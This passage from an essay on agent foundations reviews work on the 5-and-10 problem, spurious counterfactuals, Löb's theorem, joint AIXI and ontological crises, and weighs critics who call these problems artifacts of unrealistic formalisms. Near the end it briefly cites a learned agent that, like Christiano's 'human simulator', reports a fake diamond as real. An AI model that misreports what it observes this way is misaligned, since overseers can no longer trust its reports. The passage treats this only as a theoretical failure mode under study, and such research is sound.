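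This conclusion is slightly hasty, because the same argument would apply to taking the ten. As with Benson-Tilsen's search orders, the outcome depends on which proof the agent finds first. An adversary that controls the search could still steer the agent, as cousin_it's program Q did.

### Promises that the agent has to test

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give a more constructive answer to mistaken estimates of untaken actions. They begin with a problem in which self-knowledge leads to a contradiction. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows it will choose the first option should switch to the second, and vice versa, so no logically omniscient agent can follow standard decision theory here. They also mention "another, subtler issue"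 with self-knowledge, for which they cite the part of Demski and Garrabrant's survey that presents the 5-and-10 problem, without naming the problem.

Their agent faces a long series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Every time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

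- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has tested it by following its recommendations, and the running total of rewards minus promises in those tests falls without limit.

For the two bills, let five dollars count as 0.5 and ten dollars as 1. An agent that always takes the five and accurately estimates its reward as 0.5 violates the second condition, because it never tests the hypothesis "take the ten and get 1", which predicts a higher reward every time. If the agent does test the hypothesis, it gets 1 each time and the running total stays at 0. It can then meet the second condition only by raising its own estimate to 1 in all but finitely many rounds. The first condition then requires it to earn 1 on average, so it has to take the ten almost every time.

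A spurious proof does not harm this agent, because each hypothesis promises a reward only for the option it recommends. The hypothesis "Take the five, because the ten pays nothing" promises 0.5, and the agent receives 0.5 when it takes the five, but the claim about the ten has no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues do not define rewards for options the agent does not take.

Material implication, which caused the trouble in the 5-and-10 problem, also appears in one of their theorems. If an option yields a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it, and the agent can identify the option and calculate L efficiently, then the agent's average reward will be at least L in the long run. The first condition is vacuously true of an option that the agent never takes, even if L is 1, the highest possible reward. But this implies only that an agent that ignores such an option for ever must already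 be averaging the highest possible reward in the long run.

Researchers who study repeated choice usually judge an agent by its regret, which here is how much less it earns than the best single option would have paid. In the problem with the two contradictory options, an agent that always takes the safe one earns 1/2 per round. The other option would have paid 1 each time, so the agent's regret is 1/2 per round. An agent that takes each option half the time earns only 1/4 per round, but either option alone would have paid 1/2, so its regret is 1/4. The second agent therefore has less regret even though it earns half as much. An agent could reduce its regret further by randomizing in a way its environment cannot predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require this.

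They also prove that a program can satisfy their conditions, although it needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. In each round, the hypotheses bid in an auction. The winner decides what the agent does, pays its bid and keeps the reward. A hypothesis cannot bid more than it has, but every hypothesis receives a small, shrinking allowance. In one version, the first hypothesis on the list gets 1/n in round n. Suppose this hypothesis recommends throwing both bills away and needs to bid at least 0.5 to win. Its allowances over a million rounds add up to about 14.4, so it can win at most 28 times. It will always get another chance eventually, but less and less often.

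Unlike epsilon-exploration, these tests need not be random. An interviewer who can run the agent's program would therefore foresee that the agent was going to steal as a test, and would not hire it. The agent would earn nothing from the test and would correctly learn that stealing is unprofitable.

The main limitation is that the theory's guarantees hold only in the long run. They don't apply to a single choice, such as the original 5-and-10 problem. The agent also considers only the reward in the current round, so it has no reason to avoid testing an option that would do permanent damage.

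### One model of the agent and its world

Other researchers have kept expected utility and let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the risk with an example similar to the faulty hardware case. An agent might treat taking the best action as evidence that cosmic rays had damaged it, and pay a large sum to have itself reset.

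Wyeth and Hutter studied this approach in a version of AIXI. Ordinary AIXI weights each hypothesis by how well it has predicted the agent's percepts, and takes the actions as given. In their version, joint AIXI, the hypotheses generate actions and percepts together, so the agent weights them by how well they predict both. When joint AIXI considers an action, it treats that action as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

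Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses, and the five pays 5 dollars under both. Under the first, the agent takes the five 99 percent of the time, and the ten pays 10 dollars. Under the second, the agent takes the ten 99 percent of the time, but the ten pays only 2 dollars. An agent that reasons like ordinary AIXI values the ten at 6 dollars, the average of 10 and 2, so it takes the ten. An agent that reasons like joint AIXI treats taking the ten as strong evidence for the second hypothesis. It values the ten at 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.08 dollars, so it takes the five.

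In this example the mistake lasts only one round. Taking the five raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 99 percent. The next time the agent considers the ten, the evidence from its last choice cancels the evidence from the choice it is considering. It values the ten at 6 dollars, takes it and gets 10. The agent with faulty hardware could not recover this way, because each of its exceptions came from a new fault.

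According to Wyeth and Hutter, researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI fails but had not proved it. This presumed failure motivated reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers built using an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. Wyeth and Hutter prove a narrower failure in an extremely simple environment, where the reward is 1 when the agent outputs 1 and 0 when it outputs 0. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident of this pattern. The probability it gives to the whole series of rewards falls to zero, while the probability ordinary AIXI gives stays above some positive number.

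A small correction removes this failure by rescaling the probabilities in joint AIXI's model so that they add up to 1. Without it, they can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs joint AIXI considers may stop producing output. If the next symbol has probability 0.6 of being 1 and 0.2 of being 0, rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with rescaled probabilities, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. They leave open whether this also holds for environments that involve chance.

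Both results assume that an adversary picks the actions, and no program could generate the sequence that causes the failure. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so we still don't know whether it behaves well in ordinary environments. The positive result covers only percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, so an agent that never takes the ten could learn to predict everything it sees and still undervalue the ten.

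Wyeth and Hutter briefly describe another variant, which weights the same hypotheses only by how well they have predicted past percepts. In the example with two hypotheses, this variant would value the ten at 6 dollars from the start.

Meulemans and colleagues treat the correlation between an agent's action and its world as useful information. Their agents consider whole universes, each of which includes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. This matters when identical twins can each take five or ten dollars but get nothing if their choices differ. An agent that treats its twin's choice as fixed, and is 90 percent sure the twin will take the five, values the five at $4.50 and the ten at $1. An agent that is 90 percent sure its twin will do whatever it does values the five at $4.50 and the ten at $9, so it takes the ten, and so does its twin.

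They prove that an agent whose prior favours simple universes will always expect some correlation of this kind, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. But the agent finds this correlation by conditioning on its own action, which is also how the agent with faulty hardware came to undervalue the ten. An agent cannot tell by conditioning whether a correlation comes from a twin that runs the same program or from a fault that it has no reason to expect.

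The main result about behaviour assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe. Under this assumption, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, and a group of such agents approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best given its own beliefs. Further conditions are needed to reach an embedded equilibrium, in which the agents' choices are best given how similar they really are. The difference between the two equilibria allows for a spurious counterfactual. An agent that takes the five every day will learn to predict what happens each day, but the convergence theorem does not cover what would happen if it took the ten.

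Drawing on the idea of embedded agency, *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines the smallest model that predicts an agent and its environment together. This model merges any two histories that lead to the same predictions about future actions and observations, so it can lose information about what would follow from actions the agent never takes. Suppose an agent sees on the first day whether the ten is genuine or forged, and takes the five every day regardless. Both histories lead to the same future, so the joint model merges them and no longer records whether the ten is genuine. A model that takes actions as inputs would keep the histories apart, because they differ in what the ten would pay.

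### Logics of belief for agents that reflect

Löb's theorem is also a problem for models of belief that involve neither probabilities nor a search for proofs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief ignore agents that can consider sentences about their own beliefs. The theorem holds for an agent's beliefs under four conditions:

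- The agent can consider a sentence that refers to whether the agent believes it.
- If the agent believes P and believes that P implies Q, it believes Q.
- If the agent believes P, it believes that it believes P. Logicians call this positive introspection.
- The agent believes every theorem of the logic.

The most common logic of belief includes the last three conditions. It also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. With B for "the agent believes" and ⊥ for a contradiction, Ahrenbach derives the following:

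1. The agent does not believe ⊥.
2. So B⊥ → ⊥ is a theorem, because its condition is false.
3. The agent believes every theorem, so it believes B⊥ → ⊥.
4. By Löb's theorem, it believes ⊥, which contradicts step 1.

The usual logic of knowledge has a similar problem. One of its axioms is that whatever an agent knows is true. The agent therefore knows KP → P for every P, where KP means "the agent knows P". By Löb's theorem, it then knows every P, including the false ones.

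Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection, the step from believing something to believing that one believes it. In the first, an agent may believe P only if it does not believe that it fails to know P. Someone who believes that a banknote is genuine must regard it as possible that they know this, but need not believe that they believe it. The second logic is weaker and allows a belief in P as long as the agent does not know that it fails to know P. Löb's argument fails in both logics because it relies on positive introspection. An agent using either logic could accept that believing a spurious statement would make the statement true, without having to believe it.

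An agent that acts on formal proofs cannot avoid the problem this way. The corresponding step in Löb's proof, that the system can verify its own proofs, is a mathematical fact about arithmetic, so the agent's designers cannot drop it. Ahrenbach presents his logics as a complement to Critch's work on proof-searching programs, and as better suited to agents that resemble people.

The new logics have a problem of their own. In both, whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem. Let G be the sentence "The agent does not know G." If the agent knew G, then G would be true, so the agent would not know it. This proves that the agent does not know G, which is G itself. G is therefore a theorem, so the agent knows it. Logicians call this contradiction the knower paradox, and it requires neither Löb's theorem nor positive introspection. Ahrenbach insists that reflective agents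 should be able to handle sentences like G, but the models he uses to show that his logics are safe do not contain any. Beliefs can be false, so the argument does not apply to them, and his treatment of belief is more promising than his treatment of knowledge.

### Who took up the ideas

Some of these papers come partly from agent foundations itself. Demski was at MIRI when he wrote the 2023 paper with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who were at Carnegie Mellon University. They thank Sam Eisenstat, who devised Troll Bridge, and say that Garrabrant's work on logical induction partly inspired their own. They presented the paper at an established academic conference on rationality and knowledge, so it reached researchers outside the program. They report that, to their knowledge, decision theorists have not produced a formal account of the conditional probabilities an agent needs when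 its environment predicts it. This supports the view that the program found a real gap, but it would be stronger evidence if it came from people with no connection to the program.

The work on AIXI is more independent of MIRI. Hutter developed AIXI elsewhere, and Wyeth was at the University of Waterloo. But Wyeth had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety, and the two were also writing a paper with Jessica Taylor, who had worked on reflective AIXI at MIRI. Wyeth and Hutter cite MIRI's research on reflective oracles but do not mention the 5-and-10 problem.

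Most of Meulemans's collaborators were at Google, and several also had university posts. Meulemans and colleagues cite Demski and Garrabrant for the idea of embedded agency and offer an alternative to MIRI's reflective oracles. This is the best evidence here that an outside group has found the program's work useful. But they set out to explain how learning agents can predict one another, and they took from the program the general idea of an agent inside its world and some of the mathematics.

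Ahrenbach gives no institution, and his paper has placeholder text in place of a second author's name. He lists agent foundations as a keyword and cites a MIRI paper for the name "Löbian obstacle", but he does not discuss the 5-and-10 problem. He credits the logician Raymond Smullyan with pointing out in 1986 that logicians who hold beliefs about their own beliefs are exactly parallel to systems that prove things about their own proofs. So logicians were using Löb's theorem to study agents that reason about themselves before the agent foundations program began. But Smullyan's parallel is about what such agents believe, and the 5-and-10 problem also needs an agent whose actions depend on what it proves.

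There is less sign that researchers have taken up ontological crises. The bibliographic database dblp lists de Blanc's paper as a 2011 preprint, with no journal or conference. Christiano and colleagues cite it, but Oesterheld and colleagues, Ahrenbach, and Wyeth and Hutter do not. De Blanc's paper has little bearing on the papers on choice, because the agents in them receive rewards as numbers from outside and so cannot have an ontological crisis.

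## The charge that the problems are artifacts of unrealistic formalisms

Nobody handles money by reading their own source code and searching for proofs about what they will do. Critics of agent foundations suspect that its central problems come from its odd models of agents and would not trouble real agents at all. A careful critic could argue as follows:

1. Researchers derived each problem in a model with unrealistic assumptions. Programmers write the agent's goal by hand, or the agent knows its whole program, searches through proofs of any length and never acts at random.
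2. Engineers will not build real agents that fit these assumptions.
3. For an agent that does not fit them, the problem disappears or has an easy solution.
4. So solving the problem would not help anyone build or understand a real agent.

Most critics defend only part of this argument. Some predict that nobody will build agents like the ones in these formalisms. They could be right even if the problem is general, and studying such agents can still help engineers who build other kinds. Others claim that the problem vanishes under realistic assumptions, and mathematics can largely settle whether it does. Still others accept that the problem may be real but doubt that a solution would be useful.

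### Will real agents reason by proof?

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, which was considering a grant to MIRI, asked eight outside experts and four of its own technical advisers to review some of MIRI's papers anonymously. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers one paper about a proof system that reasons about its own proofs and two about predicting the results of computations before they finish. None of the papers is about ontological crises or the 5-and-10 problem, so the reviewers' objections apply to these only by extension.

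The objections to the paper on proof systems are the easiest to extend, because Gödel's and Löb's theorems cause the difficulty there too. One adviser doubted that the difficulty would ever matter, because they expected agents to be "heuristic reasoners", which use logic when it helps but do not work mainly by proving theorems. The adviser thought there would probably be easier ways to avoid the difficulty even for a theorem-proving agent. For example, its designers could keep adding axioms that let it trust its successors, up to any finite number of generations.

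The outside reviewer of the same paper was much more favourable, calling the results an important milestone and estimating that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project. The reviewer's main reservation was that nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that practical advanced AI systems will "almost certainly not be logic-based". He used logic because it is the main tool mathematicians have for stating claims like "this program outputs 7". But he did not think heuristics would avoid the difficulty, because a heuristic that approximates a method that doesn't work probably won't work very well either.

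The 5-and-10 problem is an awkward case for this reply, because the agent takes the ten when its proof search is short and the five when it is long, so a crude approximation succeeds where the ideal fails. Soares could answer that this is worse, since an agent might choose well for years and then start choosing badly when someone gives it a faster prover. That is a real concern for agents that come closer to the ideal as they improve, but a neural network can improve without becoming more like a search through proofs.

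An outside reviewer of another paper raised the related complaint that its algorithm was far too slow, with a running time double-exponential in an input n. If that means 2^(2ⁿ) steps, the program needs about 10³⁰⁸ steps when n is 10. Soares replied that he was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideals of inductive reasoning are uncomputable, so he counted any computable method as progress.

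A second adviser came closer to claiming that the problem vanishes under realistic assumptions, saying that difficulties with self-trust were probably "non-issues" for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. Soares agreed with most of this, since people trust themselves most of the time, and said that MIRI wanted to turn such intuitions into mathematics.

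Even the probabilistic agent refuses to cross in Troll Bridge, so probabilities alone are not enough. But the adviser had asked for more than probabilities. A reasoner that judged its reliability by its track record could cross after enough safe crossings, and this approach is close to Demski's preferred repair.

The forecast is a weak objection to Demski and Garrabrant because they largely accept it. They do not think anyone will write future AI systems in second-order logic, which is more expressive than the logic behind Peano arithmetic. They study agents that know their own actions to expose a confusion about what it means for an action to have consequences, not because they expect intelligent machines to have trouble with such knowledge. The confusion arises even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to choose the larger pile of money.

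Demski and Garrabrant compare themselves to a theorist arguing with a programmer. The programmer complains that nobody would ever run the theorist's abstract model because it would take far too long. The theorist never intended to run it, and wants to understand something that will also matter in programs people do run. This is a good defence if what the theorist is studying also happens in those programs. Demski and Garrabrant admit that the feature making a model impractical sometimes also makes it too unlike what it is supposed to explain. They have AIXI in mind, which has to be larger than its world, but the same could be true of an agent that searches through proofs without limit.

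### Would a solution help?

Defenders of this research disagree about why it is useful, so an objection to one defence may not affect another. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, which is another name for MIRI's research agenda, distinguish four arguments:

- Incidental utility: the research clarifies some topics that matter for AI safety, whether or not other research would do more good. For example, it may help people understand failures that result from flawed decision procedures.
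- Deconfusion: people have to become less confused about agency before they can make advanced AI do what they want. The theory they end up with need not be precise.
- Precise specification: the research will lead to a theory precise enough for people to build at least one advanced AI system from the ground up and understand how it reasons.
- Prediction: the research will lead to a theory precise enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, even one whose inner workings nobody understands.

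If the 5-and-10 problem occurs only in agents that search for proofs, it gives little support to the argument from prediction, because a theory that covers every agent has to cover neural networks too. The argument from precise specification is weakened less, because engineers who built an agent from such a theory might well have it reason by proof, and they would then need to prevent spurious proofs. The argument from deconfusion requires only that the problem reveal a real gap in people's understanding, and the argument from incidental utility requires even less.

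The forecast about engineering is a more serious objection to precise specification, because a theory for building agents is of little use if nobody builds them that way. Soares hoped that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. So far, events have supported the advisers' expectation that AI systems would develop from the machine learning methods of the time.

Critics and defenders can therefore end up arguing about different claims. Rice and Manheim note that Rohin Shah, one of the critics, seems to be arguing against precise specification, while several people at MIRI have argued for something like deconfusion. They also note that every argument for this research except incidental utility includes the claim that people cannot align advanced AI without it. This claim is much stronger than the claim that the problems are real, and someone can reject it without thinking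 that the problems are artifacts.

Part of the dispute is about how much people can build on a theory. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support at least two further levels of theory or design. Economists, for instance, have tried to get from individual preferences to markets, and from markets to inflation and recessions. Each level adds an assumption that the one below left out nothing important. If three such assumptions each have an independent 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 51 percent. A theory of ideal agents would need several such steps before it could help anyone working with a trained neural network.

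In 2017 the researcher who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety agreed that AIXI and similar theories are unsatisfying. He thought the best argument for MIRI's work was that basic science often proves useful in unexpected ways, but he had not found a case in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He roughly estimated a 20 percent chance that mature results would help significantly if people did little other research on alignment, and a 10 percent chance once he took other research into account. He was more hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of.

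Soares replied that AIXI had influenced the field so little partly because it combined ideas that researchers were already using. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes was a better guide to what basic theory can do. He also argued that small early design choices can do lasting damage. The programming language C, designed in the early 1970s, marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, and this choice still causes many security flaws. Listing payoffs from lowest to highest, which can make a proof-based agent take the five, is a similar small choice, but it does damage only if someone builds such an agent.

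The 2017 assessment also treated the research's limited support among AI researchers as evidence against it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, as the assessment partly shows. It considered MIRI's decision theory a significant advance in philosophy although few professional philosophers had taken it up, which it attributed to poor communication and social barriers. It did not excuse the lack of interest among AI researchers in the same way, because it had no comparable expert judgement in favour of that part of the work.

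### Is intelligence the kind of thing that has a theory?

Richard Ngo's objection is more general. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, dates his phrase "realism about rationality" to September 2018. He used it for a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity for both planets and tennis balls. Biological fitness has no such formula, because whether thick fur helps an animal depends on the climate, its predators and much else. If intelligence is more like fitness, studying an ideal agent may teach us very little about the agents people build.

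One reader defended the search for simple theories by comparing it to early astronomy. Astronomers who insisted that planets move in circles were wrong, but their successors, rather than those of sceptics who expected no rule at all, found the true orbits. Ngo replied that planetary motion is unusually easy to formalise, and that people who want to know what makes a company succeed would do better to experiment than to write elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

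Ngo has since changed his mind. In a comment on *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), he wrote that he now basically endorses something very close to the view he had criticised, and that people should study sociology and ethics much more in the way they study physics. He did not explain there why he had changed his mind or mention any of the three concepts, so his reversal does little to answer his earlier objection.

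Altair's essay describes agent foundations as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He wants to understand something in the real world, but he spends his time reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems, and he finds it hard to see how an experiment would help. He thinks people already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it. He takes as his model the theory of computation, which Turing worked out without experiments.

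The longest reply, from an anonymous commenter who does not work in AI safety, rejects almost all of this. People cannot experiment on a superintelligence, but they can study human beings and cheap, widely available AI models. If a theory of agency yields no insight into either, the commenter sees no reason to trust what it implies about the first truly powerful systems. The commenter also suspects that people overestimate how often elegant theories describe the world, because they remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Computation may be an unusually easy concept to formalise.

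Another commenter, aysja, answered that many basic scientific concepts, including relativity and information theory, began with philosophical or mathematical thinking. Most experiments are forgotten too, and a few great successes can justify a method that usually fails. The anonymous commenter replied that these theories were accepted because scientists later checked them against observations. This point is stronger, but it shows only that theories must be tested eventually. Altair said that he intends to apply his theory and constantly worries about whether its assumptions match reality, but after a little over three years he does not yet have a theory to test.

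Altair's example of Turing is also doubtful. He wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation to build better computers. Other commenters objected that Turing was answering a question in pure mathematics, posed by David Hilbert, and that the practical use came later. Altair said he was not very confident of his account. If the commenters are right, Turing is a poor example of someone who chose a theory for its practical value, though his theory still described real machines that hardly anyone had in mind.

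Some predictions from the wider field are already testable. Cole Wyeth reported in the same discussion that he had expected language models to predict sequences drawn from the distribution behind AIXI reasonably well without special training, and that they apparently do. He called the connection loose. The result suggests that one of the field's idealizations is relevant to current AI systems, but it is not evidence about ontological crises or spurious counterfactuals. To meet the anonymous commenter's challenge on those problems, someone could check whether a trained agent keeps avoiding a good action because it has never tried that action. A comparable test for spurious proofs is much harder to think of, because current systems do not choose their actions by searching for proofs about themselves.

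### Why people take the ten

Konstantin Surkov, a reader of MIRI's blog, made the plainest objection in an exchange with Demski in the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant. He wrote that people also reason about their own actions, yet choose the ten without difficulty, and he asked which part of this process nobody could formalise.

Demski agreed that a person is unlikely to get stuck on the five, but said the difficulty appears when researchers try to write down a reasoner that treats itself as part of the world. When another commenter suggested that people who know they will take the ten can think about someone almost exactly like them who takes the five, Garrabrant replied, "Sure. How do you do that?"

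Part of the answer may be that people don't know themselves very well. Another commenter pointed out that people reason with a simplified model of themselves. In the commenter's example, it is 10 p.m. and someone has a report due at 10 the next morning. They know they think badly at 1 a.m. and will need some sleep, so they decide to work for a while, go to bed at 12:30 and get up at 5:30. This model is good enough for planning an evening but far too rough for proving what they will do. People also build it from long experience of themselves and others, which a new AI system would not have.

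The objection shows that an agent can be part of its world, think about itself and still choose sensibly, but not that the method is easy to write down. People recognise faces easily, yet programmers struggled for a long time to say how. Engineers got around that problem by training neural networks on examples, without fully explaining how people do it. The same approach might get around the 5-and-10 problem. That would leave Demski's puzzle unsolved but make it less urgent for anyone building an agent.

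### Which assumptions the problems need

Whether the problems disappear under realistic assumptions depends on which assumption one drops. In the table, which applies Wimsatt's idea of robustness, each column drops one assumption, and each entry shows whether the problem remains. The middle row covers the formal version of the 5-and-10 problem, in which the agent finds a spurious proof.

| | Hand-written goal | Full knowledge of one's own code | Unlimited proof search | No randomness |
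|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological crisis | Partly: the goal may stay defined but refer to the wrong thing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5-and-10 problem | Yes | Yes, if the agent still knows its decision rule; otherwise no | Yes, if the limit is high enough | Not in the simple case; unclear with an identical twin |
| Spurious counterfactual | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

Of the four assumptions, only the hand-written goal is relevant to ontological crises. De Blanc's agent doesn't prove anything about its own program, and his models already allow for chance. An agent that learns its goal may never reach a point where the goal is undefined, and an agent with a single fixed prior never will. Both can still pursue the wrong thing, as Christiano's human simulator does when it reports that a fake diamond is real. The sudden breakdown is therefore partly an artifact of how de Blanc set up his agent,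 but connecting a goal to a new model would be difficult under other setups too.

Even a sceptic can find this difficulty plausible. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers, speculating about why MIRI studied uncertainty about logic, wondered what an AI with values defined in terms of atoms would do if it decided that atoms were not real. Soares more or less agreed that this was a reason to care.

The 5-and-10 problem depends much more on its assumptions, but not on whether the goal was programmed or learned. An agent that had learned to want money would still take the five if it compared payoffs by the same search for proofs. The agent also does not need to know all of its own code. The Löbian argument uses only the agent's proof search and its rule for acting on the results, so hiding the rest of the program from the agent would not prevent the problem. Hiding the search and the rule as well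 would remove the spurious proof, but the agent could then no longer recognise a copy of itself.

In theory, the problem can still arise when the proof search is limited, because Critch's theorem covers limited searches. On a real computer, however, it would arise only for an agent that is very good at finding one particular kind of proof, or that gets the proof from someone else. This restriction is the best argument for calling the spurious proof an artifact.

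Randomness is the most effective remedy for both kinds of mistaken estimate, but it has to be real. Garrabrant warned that giving the agent uncertainty about its action without any exploration would be worse, because the uncertainty would not be justified. In his view, private random bits that affect only the agent's choice in effect let it intervene on its own action from outside. It can then compare the results of each action as an experimenter would.

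But that is also an idealization. It fails if something else in the world responds to the agent's policy, as the security guard's interviewer does, or if the only randomness comes from a damaging fault. Spurious counterfactuals therefore persist in some realistic settings, though an agent that can safely try each action many times should soon stop having them.

An important limitation of the table is that real agents often break several assumptions at once. A trained neural network might have learned its goals from examples, be unable to work out its own behaviour from its parameters, prove nothing before it acts and choose partly at random. The argument for the spurious proof would not apply to this network, but the network could still learn to seek the appearance of a diamond, or undervalue an action that it stopped trying early in training.

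Future engineers might also bring back some of the assumptions. The paper on proof systems that Open Philanthropy's reviewers read was partly about software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Such a program would have detailed information about its own code and would act on what it could prove. If it also compared the payoffs of updating and not updating, its designers would have to make sure that a spurious proof could not determine its choice.
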